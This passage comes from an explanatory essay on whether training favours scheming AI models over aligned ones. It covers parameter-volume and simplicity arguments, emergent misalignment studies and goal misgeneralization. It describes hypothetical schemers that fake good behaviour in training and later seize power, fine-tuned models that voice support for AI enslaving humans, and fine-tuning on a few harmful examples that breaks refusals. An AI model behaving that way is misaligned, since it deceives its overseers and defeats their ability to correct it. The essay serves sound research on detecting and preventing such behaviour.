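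Fifty bits is still small compared with the volume differences between trained networks in earlier sections, which ran to thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Carlsmith reckons that one step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates, so a preference for aligned models worth 50 steps would cancel the gap. Hubinger describes developers as being some number of bits "underwater". He thinks a simple measure such as combining several models might be enough if the number is 10, while 10,000 might require fundamentally changing how people train AI. He says the true number is unclear. He guesses that checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception is worth about two bits.

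The estimate also depends on how the network stores its goals, which nobody knows. In Carlsmith's database, the intended goal could be entry 12,634 or entry 3. Training focuses on the intended goal, and if that makes a concept easier to point to, the aligned model benefits too.

### How free is a schemer's goal?

Only some goals turn a capable model into a schemer. The goal has to extend beyond the episode, and it has to give the model a reason to behave well in training. A model whose only goal is to get gold coins in the current episode, for example, has no use for power later. Many random settings of the goal parameters might not encode any goal, and a network without a goal would score badly.

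Requiring the goal to motivate scheming reduces the schemers' advantage without necessarily removing it. If only one setting in a million gives such a goal, the requirement reduces the schemers' volume by about 20 bits. If the aligned goal reduces volume by 50 bits, schemers still have an advantage of 30 bits, or about a billion to one. In terms of the LLC, a requirement such as "far enough in the future" cuts off part of the space but leaves the rest flat, so it changes the constant in the volume formula but not the exponent.

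Hubinger thinks that extending a goal to the long term is easy. A model that already looks for gold coins only has to start caring about gold coins forever, and it can use its existing ability to plan. One reader of the talk doubted this, arguing that a model can't have a long-term goal unless it can represent the long term and plan for it. Some goals that are useful in training also depend on a time limit, such as wrapping up work when time is nearly out, and it isn't obvious what their long-term versions would be.

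Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to agree with Hubinger. Training tends to produce robust high-level representations, and a goal defined in terms of these would carry over to longer horizons. "Gold coins", for example, means the same thing next year as today. But the paper also says that a system might have long-term goals in some contexts and harmless short-term ones in others, and a goal that depends on context takes more parameters to specify.

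A completely free goal also may not last. Hubinger says that once a schemer's goal is long-term, gradient descent would change it further only because of regularization, the penalties that developers add to keep a network simple. But if nothing holds the goal parameters in place, regularization and the noise in stochastic gradient descent can move them. Carlsmith points out that a schemer that expected training to replace its goal with something simpler would have less reason to behave well during training. Hubinger answers that a model could reason about which kind of model training favors, and behave well because it might be that kind. Carlsmith doubts that this would persuade a model that could tell its goal was not yet the simplest possible.

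If simplicity alone determines a schemer's goal, and "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal, the argument also makes the strange prediction that a model trained entirely on gold coins will end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, and most stories about schemers give them goals that resemble something from their training. The objection is a little weaker against the volume version, which spreads the probability over all the goals that work, so the simplest is only the most likely single goal. But the volume version still gives no special weight to gold coins unless training makes them easier to point to.

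### Do networks keep their goals in one place?

The argument so far assumes that the goal can be swapped while the rest of the network stays the same. Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that training is unlikely to produce such networks, because a separate "goal slot" is inefficient. A network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for the task at hand. In practice, training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

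If they are right, k could be close to zero. The parameters that gave a network the goal of getting coins would be the same ones that made it good at finding coins, so changing those parameters would raise a schemer's loss as much as an aligned model's.

Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal objective might not act like a goal. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even with a very large number of proposals, they expect the system to choose something like having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than blackmailing the administration, because the classifier has learned only the simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in its training data. So scoring plans by an objective is not enough to make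 a system pursue that objective in clever ways, which a schemer has to do.

Proponents reply that training a network end to end doesn't rule out separate parts, since evolution also selected whole organisms and they turned out to be highly modular. They add that people seem to have something like internal goals, and that some people scheme. One proponent argued that a general ability to search for solutions might appear in networks because it compresses many separate skills into one, but was skeptical that this happens in current architectures.

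The second reply starts from the assumption that the slot exists. A commenter sketched a system whose world model predicts a long list of outcomes for each possible action. The goal is a list of weights, one for each prediction, and the system takes the action with the highest weighted sum. Training adjusts only these weights. If the system is clever enough to understand its training, two kinds of goal score well: those that closely track reward, and those that put most of their weight on long-run outcomes of almost any kind. A random list of weights is much more likely to be of the second kind.

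A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. For a random weighted sum of 100 uncorrelated predictions that vary equally, the chance of a correlation above 0.9 with one particular target is about 1 in 10^37, while sums that depend mostly on long-run outcomes could be quite common. This is the strongest form of the free-goal argument. But the calculation assumes a built-in goal slot and a fixed world model that already does all the reasoning a schemer needs, so it sets m, in the earlier notation, to zero.

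### What an aligned model leaves free

Aligned models have free parameters too. Most of a large network's flat directions probably have nothing to do with its goals, and those that both kinds of model share cancel out when their volumes are compared. An aligned model can also have unusual preferences, or none, about anything that training never tests, as long as it pursues what its developers intended. There can be many ways to point to the same intention, which is why Hubinger counts more Luthers than Christs. Any parameters that a schemer needs for plotting are free in a model that doesn't plot, which is another way of describing m.

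A schemer works out what its training rewards and then does it. A reader of Hubinger's talk asked why an aligned model couldn't have "do what the developers are training me to do" as its actual goal and work out the details in the same way. That goal looks about as short as "paperclips, in the long run". Hubinger answered that the schemer builds its pointer to what training rewards afresh each time it runs, and corrects it whenever it learns more. The corrigible model stores its pointer in its parameters, and if the pointer is slightly wrong, learning more about the world won't fix it. In the same way, a duckling that follows a person will keep following that person even after it finds out who its mother is.

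After talking to Hubinger, the reader came to agree with him about one case, a model that stores very little in its parameters, perhaps not much more than the laws of physics, and derives everything else as it runs. Such a model has no stored concept of what its developers want, so an aligned goal would have to spell it out in full. Carlsmith's estimate instead assumes a model that stores thousands of human concepts and can point to any of them using few bits. Present-day language models are clearly closer to the model Carlsmith assumes, since pretraining has taught them such concepts. The free-goal argument is therefore much weaker for them than Hubinger's comparison suggests, though 50 bits would still be a large factor.

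### What scheming costs

The main argument Carlsmith knows of against schemers that concerns the finished model, rather than the path to it, is that schemers have to do extra reasoning. They have to work out that a high score serves their goal and judge when to stop cooperating. Carlsmith suggests that this might take additional parameters, particularly if a network's goals and abilities are mixed together.

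Hubinger replies that extra reasoning makes a model slower, not more complex. The schemer already has an optimizer, and applying it to one more question requires no new parameters. The network can compute the conclusion "I should do what the developers want" in its activations, the temporary values it produces for each input, so it doesn't have to store that conclusion in its weights.

How far this helps depends on the architecture. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row, and a step in one layer usually can't use another layer's parameters. An extra step may therefore need its own parameters, which would increase m. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can reuse the same parameters for every step, so an extra step mostly just takes more time.

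Hubinger accepts that time counts against schemers, and calls it the one respect in which they simply lose. He doesn't expect developers to be able to rely on this to avoid schemers, because he thinks selecting for speed produces worse models. His evidence comes from language models of different sizes trained to translate. Models barely large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. This is only indirect evidence about speed, because the models varied in size. He also considers a milder pressure, in which training rewards a model for keeping its reasoning short on each input. That would discourage scheming on easy questions, where it is wasted effort, but perhaps not on hard ones, where the model has to reason at length anyway.

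Belrose and Pope think the architecture poses more serious obstacles to scheming. They describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. They also note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to switch from cooperation to betrayal in response to subtle cues.

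The usual reply is that anyone discussing powerful AI already assumes that training overcame such obstacles. An aligned model that runs a company also has to plan years ahead, predict how people will react, and notice when its situation changes. If it has those abilities, both models share them and they cancel out of the comparison. Then m covers only the connection between the schemer's goal and its good behavior, and whatever determines when that behavior stops.

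That could be a small number of parameters, but k could be small too. Belrose and Pope show why the two have to be compared by parodying the free-choice argument. Outside its training data, an overfitting network can compute something very simple, such as a constant, while a network that generalizes has to do something complicated. The free-choice argument would therefore give overfitting networks more volume. They have less because, like the memorizer in the one-megabyte file, they need more parameters to store the training answers than the freedom saves. A schemer doesn't have to store a table of answers, so it surely needs far fewer extra parameters, but schemers still have less volume if that number is larger than the number needed to point to an aligned goal.

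## How does pretraining change which volume matters?

A language model may get its goals mainly from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. If so, the volume that matters for scheming is the volume around the pretrained weights.

### A Gaussian around the pretrained weights

A simple way to formalize this is to replace the initialization distribution with a Gaussian of width s around the pretrained weights θ₀:

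μ_s(θ) ∝ exp(−|θ − θ₀|² / 2s²)

Suppose an aligned model and a schemer do equally well in post-training. The weights have to move 3s to reach the aligned model and 5s to reach the schemer, measured along the directions that lead to each. The density at the aligned model is higher by a factor of

exp((5² − 3²) / 2) = e⁸ ≈ 3,000

If the regions around the two models are equally large, the aligned model is about 3,000 times as probable. The schemer has more total probability only if its region is more than 3,000 times as large, an advantage of about 11.5 bits. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer might save 50 bits on its goal, which would be more than enough. The schemer would have to be almost 9s away for its distance to cancel that saving. If the schemer is nearer than the aligned model, distance favors the schemer instead.

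The result is sensitive to s. Halving s raises the factor from 3,000 to e³², or about 80 trillion, and doubling s lowers it to e², or about 7. Unlike the width of an initialization distribution, s has no predefined value, and a sensible choice would reflect how far post-training tends to move the weights. The formula also uses the same width in every direction, although pretraining constrains some directions much more than others.

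The distances have to be measured along the relevant directions because, with billions of parameters, nearly every draw from the Gaussian is far from its center. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the typical distance is about 63,000s. Almost all of that distance is in directions that don't affect which solution the model implements.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that the total distance the weights move can be misleading. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, with two methods. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. Evolution strategies add random noise to all the weights, score the results, and move towards the noise that scored well. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, GRPO reached 74.5% accuracy and evolution strategies 75.1%, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far.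 Models all along the straight line between the two solutions also performed well.

Most of the longer journey was a random walk in directions irrelevant to the task. The theory of Hoy and colleagues predicts a drift of

distance ≈ α · √(d·T / N)

for learning rate α, d parameters, T steps and N noisy copies per step. With their settings (0.00075, about 4 billion, 100 and 30), this comes to about 87, and they measured 87.3.

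### What random perturbation finds

Guess and check is hopeless for a large network with random weights, but it becomes practical near pretrained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured what share of the noisy copies beat the original on a task by a given margin. That share rose steadily with model size. The copies were mostly specialists, so noise that helped with one task often hurt others.

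Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that learned to continue curves. Without pretraining, noise barely changed its predictions. After pretraining on straight lines alone, it already continued lines almost perfectly, so noise couldn't improve its predictions. Nearby networks continued the same curve in many different ways only after pretraining on several kinds of curve. If the same holds for language models, pretraining on varied human text should produce varied nearby models. Gan and Isola suggest that these might differ in personality as well as skill, which would be directly relevant to scheming, but they tested mainly skills.

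They also turned the finding into a training method that makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, keeps the best ones (usually 50), and combines their answers by vote. On grade-school math problems, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

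Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. They added a fixed random bias to the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, and then selected and voted as before. On a set of harder math problems, this raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of guesses, and sampling 50 answers from the unmodified model and voting gave 77.7%. The training method's success is therefore weak evidence that experts are hidden in the surrounding weights, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule them out.

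The measurements of single noisy copies are harder to dismiss because they don't involve voting. Small weight changes mostly shift the logits in proportion to the noise. Dufour and colleagues found that this proportional shift accounted for 90% of the changes in the model's preferred token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004. Gan and Isola used a higher level, 0.005, when they measured the share of improved copies. Even so, finding a nearby model that is better at puzzles is weak evidence that there is one with different goals.

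### How few directions post-training needs

Researchers can also test whether fine-tuning still works when it is restricted to a few directions. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only 200 numbers, which a random projection spread over all the weights of RoBERTa, an early language model. This achieved 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on a test of recognizing paraphrases. Pretraining reduced the number of directions needed, and larger models tended to need fewer.

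In a room, a random line through a point will almost always hit a given plane if extended far enough, but almost never a given wire. Similarly, a search limited to 200 random directions is likely to reach a good solution only if good solutions form a vast sheet that extends in all but about 200 of the parameter space's dimensions.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school math problems. Adjusting just 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%. They suggest that an example answer makes the model absorb many irrelevant details, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the task.

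The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so someone who already had the pretrained model and the fixed projection could specify the improved model with 208 bits. The estimated volume of Pythia 31M under random initialization corresponds to more than a billion bits, although that model is over 200 times smaller. Compared with 208 bits, a 50-bit difference between a schemer's goal and an aligned one no longer looks negligible.

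However, the model could already solve most of these problems, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar ones in pretraining. Installing a new goal could take many more bits than improving a familiar skill. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that 30 noisy copies per step are enough to tune billions of parameters, perhaps because so few directions matter.

### Flat in most directions, steep in a few

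In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how far an aligned model's weights can move before it stops behaving well. They added noise to the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested their knowledge, math, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to some noise level and then collapsed. The flat region was larger in bigger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that noise of 0.01 per weight leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions.

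The basin looks flat partly because Chen and colleagues scored each answer only as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. When they instead used the probabilities the model assigned to answers, the sharp-edged basin became a smooth slope.

Adding noise of 0.01 to each of 7.6 billion weights moves a model a total distance of about 870. GRPO moved the smaller Qwen3-4B a distance of only 1 and more than tripled its accuracy on Countdown. Training can therefore change behavior a lot well inside a region where random movement changes almost nothing.

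Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in which to change a model's parameters and found that a very short move along it destroyed all the abilities they tested. Ten steps of training on harmful requests broke down a model's refusals while leaving its other abilities intact. They also cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. So a large volume of safe models around an aligned one protects it against random drift, but much less against training that pushes its parameters in a particular direction.

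### When narrow training has broad effects

In emergent misalignment, post-training on a narrow task can lead to a broadly misaligned solution even though others would also fit the data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

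A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged could also have fitted the training data, but training produced a broadly misaligned model instead. The broad misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues added context in which the user asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Training on the same code can therefore lead to different solutions, depending on what the context implies about the assistant's intentions.

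In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite work by Soligo and colleagues which found that the general solution is much easier to achieve than the narrow one, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B to give risky financial advice under 29 learning-rate schedules, hoping to push training into a different solution. None of the schedules combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behavior elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset, and changing the learning rate is a mild intervention, so a more targeted method might still find a narrow solution.

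The general solution could be easier because a narrow one has to encode both the bad behavior and when it applies. The general solution could also reuse something the model already has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies internal features that represent misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona", and shows that strengthening or weakening them changes how misaligned a model is. According to *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, training on different narrow harmful datasets changes the weights in similar directions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds that removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning on one harmful topic reduces emergent misalignment, often even when those weights were identified using a different topic.

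Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model process identical text, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Across four unrelated topics, the differences lay largely along the same few directions. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes that behavior spread.

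Nadaf also measured how a behavioral loss changed along the weight directions shared by three misaligned models. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, and its total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. He found no flat directions, which one might expect if the general solution were easy to reach because it filled a lot of volume. Steep directions contain less volume, but a short move along them has a large effect, so gradient descent may be able to use them quickly. The misaligned solution would then have an advantage under the Gaussian because it is close to the Gaussian's center rather than because its region is large.

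None of this is scheming. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A schemer trying to get through training would hide the view that AI should enslave humans, not announce it. The fine-tuning also rewarded harmful answers, whereas a schemer would have to come out of training that rewards good ones. Betley and colleagues did find that the models were more willing to deceive, but that is only one part of scheming.

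### Are aligned goals nearby?

On one reading, these results are encouraging, because if a little bad advice can bring out a generally malicious character, good advice should be able to bring out a generally helpful one. Human text is full of helpful characters, and training would only have to connect concepts the model already has, like honesty, to its behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this by showing that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, can reverse emergent misalignment. An aligned goal may therefore be only a short distance from the pretrained weights.

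The same text could also shorten the distance to a schemer, because it explains how people train AI systems and contains many stories about deception. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that the features that grew stronger in four models after misaligned fine-tuning included ones related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the source of the features that caused misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A model that already has such concepts needs fewer extra parameters to become a schemer, which strengthens the free-goal argument.

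If pretraining brings both solutions closer, their distances matter less. Suppose the aligned model is now 1s away and the schemer 1.2s. The factor in favor of the aligned model falls from 3,000 to e^0.22, or about 1.25. The schemer would then be more probable if its volume were more than about 1.25 times the aligned model's.

A model that has learned a villain's personality would still have to change further to follow a scheming strategy. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when a particular trigger appears in the user's message, so a pretrained model can learn to misbehave conditionally. But their training data contained the trigger, whereas ordinary post-training rewards good behavior without demonstrating the betrayal. It is unknown how far pretrained weights are from those of a model that works out the whole strategy for itself.

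### How far does reinforcement learning move the weights?

For an ideal Bayesian learner, longer training would not weaken the argument from distance if schemers and aligned models earn the same reward. But in practice, weights drift, especially in directions that reward doesn't constrain. A random walk that lasts 100 times as long spreads ten times as far. If s grew tenfold in this way, the factor of 3,000 in the original example would shrink to 1.08.

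Several studies have measured how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it altered only 5% to 30% of the parameters across ten models and seven training algorithms. The changes still spanned almost all the directions available to each weight matrix. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test and found more change, though still much less than supervised fine-tuning causes:

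| Training | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, three models | 0.6% to 18.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on math or code, 1.5 billion parameters | 46% to 54% |
| Longer reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, same starting model | 36% to 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30 billion parameters | 92% |

The third row, which includes training for more than 3,000 steps, suggests that longer training changes more of the weights, although the tasks also differed. The number of weights counted as changed also depends on how the software stores numbers. The usual format keeps so few digits that rounding can erase a change of less than a few tenths of a percent. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change.

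It is less clear whether the movement continues. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *PRISM* that most of it happened in the first 200 to 400 steps of reinforcement learning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports that weights move in a nearly straight line throughout training. If the movement levels off, a much longer run might not take the model much further from its starting point. If it continues in a straight line at the same rate, ten times as many steps would take the model ten times as far, and its closeness to the starting point early in training would matter little.

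The starting point may also be later than the end of pretraining. Runwal and colleagues studied mid-training, an intermediate stage in which models trained on about 27 billion tokens of high-quality text, much of it math, code and science. This stage changed more than 90% of the weights, while the reinforcement learning that followed changed about 5%. Reinforcement learning made almost the same changes with or without mid-training, but was far more effective after it. For these models, the Gaussian should be centered on the mid-trained weights, because the same changes to different starting weights produce a different kind of model.

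These measurements cover models with up to 30 billion parameters and count changed weights or total movement. Neither quantity measures how far a model has moved in the directions that separate a schemer from an aligned model. Adjusting 13 numbers was enough to change a model's math scores greatly, so training that barely moves the weights overall could still move them a long way in those directions.

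## What does parameter volume predict outside the training distribution?

A schemer and an aligned model may differ only on inputs unlike the training data, such as a real opportunity to take power. Parameter volume still makes a prediction about those inputs. Every network that fits the training set S also gives some output on an input x* that it has never seen, and the posterior weighs these outputs by volume:

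P(output y at x* | S) = sum of P(f|S) over all functions f with f(x*) = y

If networks that would seize the opportunity take up 10% of the volume that fits S, a randomly drawn network that fits S has a 10% chance of seizing it.

The comparisons of SGD with random sampling described earlier used test data of the same kind as the training data, so it is much less clear whether trained networks follow the posterior outside the training distribution. There seem to be no published measurements of how random networks that fit a training set behave on inputs unlike it.

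*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) uses "posterior" in a different sense, to mean the probability of a label given an input under the training distribution. That probability is undefined for inputs that never occur in the distribution, and the paper finds that networks behave unpredictably on them, giving answers that vary with the random seed. The posterior over functions is also defined for these inputs. Where the training data don't determine an output, it spreads probability over several answers, so it would predict some variation between seeds.

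### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a robot has to move left or right. The input x is 1 if the exit is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and y gives the direction of a coin in the same way. The developers want the robot to go to the coin, but in every training example the coin is at the exit, so x and y are equal. The network's output is

a·x + b₁·b₂·y

where a positive output means "go right". Each of the three weights is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The coin has two weights to represent the extra processing it might take to recognize one.

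Training requires the output to match the coin's direction, so a + b₁·b₂ has to equal 1. Seven of the 27 settings satisfy this.

| Rule | Weights | Settings | Share of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the exit | a = 1, and b₁ or b₂ (or both) is 0 | 5 | 71% |
| Go to the coin | a = 0, and b₁ = b₂ = 1 or b₁ = b₂ = −1 | 2 | 29% |

When the coin and the exit are in opposite directions, a random network that fits the training data therefore has a 71% chance of going to the exit. For this network, that rule is simpler, but it is not what the developers intended. If they had wanted the robot to go to the exit, the same volumes would have favored the intended rule. If recognizing the coin took three weights instead of two, the exit rule's share would rise to 83%.

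More examples with the coin at the exit don't change these shares, while a single example with the coin elsewhere eliminates the exit rule.

Even if SGD matched the posterior on ordinary test data, that would not show which rule SGD learns. When the coin is at the exit, the coin rule and the exit rule always give the same, correct answer. SGD could learn the exit rule in every run or in none, and its test answers would still agree perfectly with those of networks sampled at random from the posterior.

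The strong volume hypothesis, which Scherlis and Belrose doubt, fails in this network. If the weights can take any value and start at a = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.1, following the gradient in tiny steps leads to a ≈ 0.94 and b₁·b₂ ≈ 0.06, so the exit almost entirely determines the output. The coin's weights grow slowly at first because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If they start at 0.9 instead, the result is reversed, with a ≈ 0.07 and b₁·b₂ ≈ 0.93.

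The same ambiguity arises in image classification. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) describes networks trained on pictures that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph. Both halves predict the label, but the networks use the digit and ignore the photograph. The paper proposes training a collection of models that fit the data in different ways. It also says simplicity bias is not a property of networks themselves, although random networks already show it.

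Extra data can change which feature a network prefers if the simpler feature is sometimes wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies the minimum description length principle to such choices. Suppose the exit rule takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the coin rule, but its occasional mistakes add an average of 0.1 bits per example. Beyond 1,000 examples, the coin rule gives the shorter total description. If the exit rule never makes a mistake in training, its total description stays shorter however much data is added. A schemer that always behaves as if aligned in training is like the exit rule in this second case.

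### The agent that ran past the coin

The coin-game experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the game, CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, they still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

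It is hard to say how often this happens, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a policy that only moved right, jumping or ducking at random. They think the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding obstacles, and they show a level in which it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin less often than a baseline, which in their case was an agent that couldn't see the coin.

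More than two rules fit the training levels. The agent's network has one output that chooses moves and another that estimates future reward. The reward estimate was much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and it peaked where the agent touched the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went on through it every time. The network had learned something like "go right" for choosing moves and something like "be at the wall" for estimating reward. Counting even this small system as having a single goal would be misleading.

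Such failures may have causes other than volume. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to value keys because they picked up keys more often than they opened chests. That would make key-collecting easier to learn even if it had less volume.

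*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses a similar ambiguity in frogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, because both habits catch the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope reply that goals don't have such precise contents, and that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. Their reply is reasonable while those situations resemble training. But once someone moves the coin, "go right" and "get the coin" predict different behavior, so developers have good reason to care which one describes their agent.

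Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that, across many tasks and architectures, performance on familiar data predicts performance on fairly different data very well. This is reassuring about skills in general, but it doesn't distinguish between two rules that score equally well on the familiar data.

### How much variety is enough?

The remedy mentioned earlier, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, changed only about 2,000 of 100,000 levels. In the softer version of the posterior, if each of these levels halved the weight of "go right", together they would cancel a volume advantage of 2^2000, or about 600 orders of magnitude. This calculation is rough because it treats rewards as labels, but it shows how a small share of the data can outweigh a large difference in volume.

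*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to get them anywhere in the level. The training data didn't guarantee this, since the strategy "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" would have fitted it too.

Agents that searched mazes for cheese were less flexible. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, they later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

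*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes these cases by the share of levels that are "distinguishing", which is α in training and β after deployment. A level is distinguishing if the intended goal and a proxy, such as going right, call for different behavior. The worst case has α near 0 and β near 1.

Developers can raise α in CoinRun by moving the coin. Raising α is harder with a schemer, because a schemer misbehaves only where it expects to get away with it. A simulated opportunity to take power is a distinguishing example only if the schemer mistakes it for a real one.

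A person can sometimes supply the missing information directly. Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary method compares training levels with unlabeled test levels and proposes two possible goals. After a person picked the right goal and the agent trained further on it, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Choosing between two goals takes only one bit of information, but someone first has to find an example on which the two goals differ.

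Average accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can hide what individual networks have learned. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies language models that learn to turn statements into questions. A model can move either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front, and the two rules give different answers on unfamiliar sentences. Every training run that settled into stable behavior had either 100% or 0% accuracy on those sentences. The mix of sentence types in the training data affected which rule was more likely, and more varied mixes led to more runs that never settled.

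If runs like these sampled from the posterior, the share that ended with each rule would estimate the rules' relative volumes. An average accuracy of 50% could mean that every model is unreliable, or that half consistently follow the wrong rule. The second possibility would be more worrying for scheming.

### Which feature counts as simple?

Predicting behavior from simplicity requires knowing which features are simple for the network. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents in similar mazes generally followed shape more than color, and that crosses had an especially strong influence. Both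 studies used convolutional networks and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the general type of network doesn't determine which feature an agent follows.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and color. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Training had never required a choice between two objects, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would reach more often.

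The effect of training order is harder to reconcile with a volume count, because a posterior based on all the data would be the same in either order. Of these agents, 96 trained on one goal object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new feature. Reversing the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

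Brown and Young therefore predict preferences from the whole training history. They simulate how a few hidden variables, which represent the value of different features, would change as each stage rewards its own goal. The method predicted preferences well even for kinds of training history that they had not used to fit it. Developers also train language models in stages, and emergent misalignment shows that a late stage can affect behavior on inputs very different from its own data.

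### An error bound that allows for unfamiliar inputs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that, unlike the theory behind the LLC, does not assume independent data points from a single distribution. It combines singular learning theory with the theory behind Solomonoff induction. For any parameter setting w*, any tolerance ε and any sequence of N inputs with yes-or-no labels,

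learner's total error ≤ C + N·ε + total error of w*

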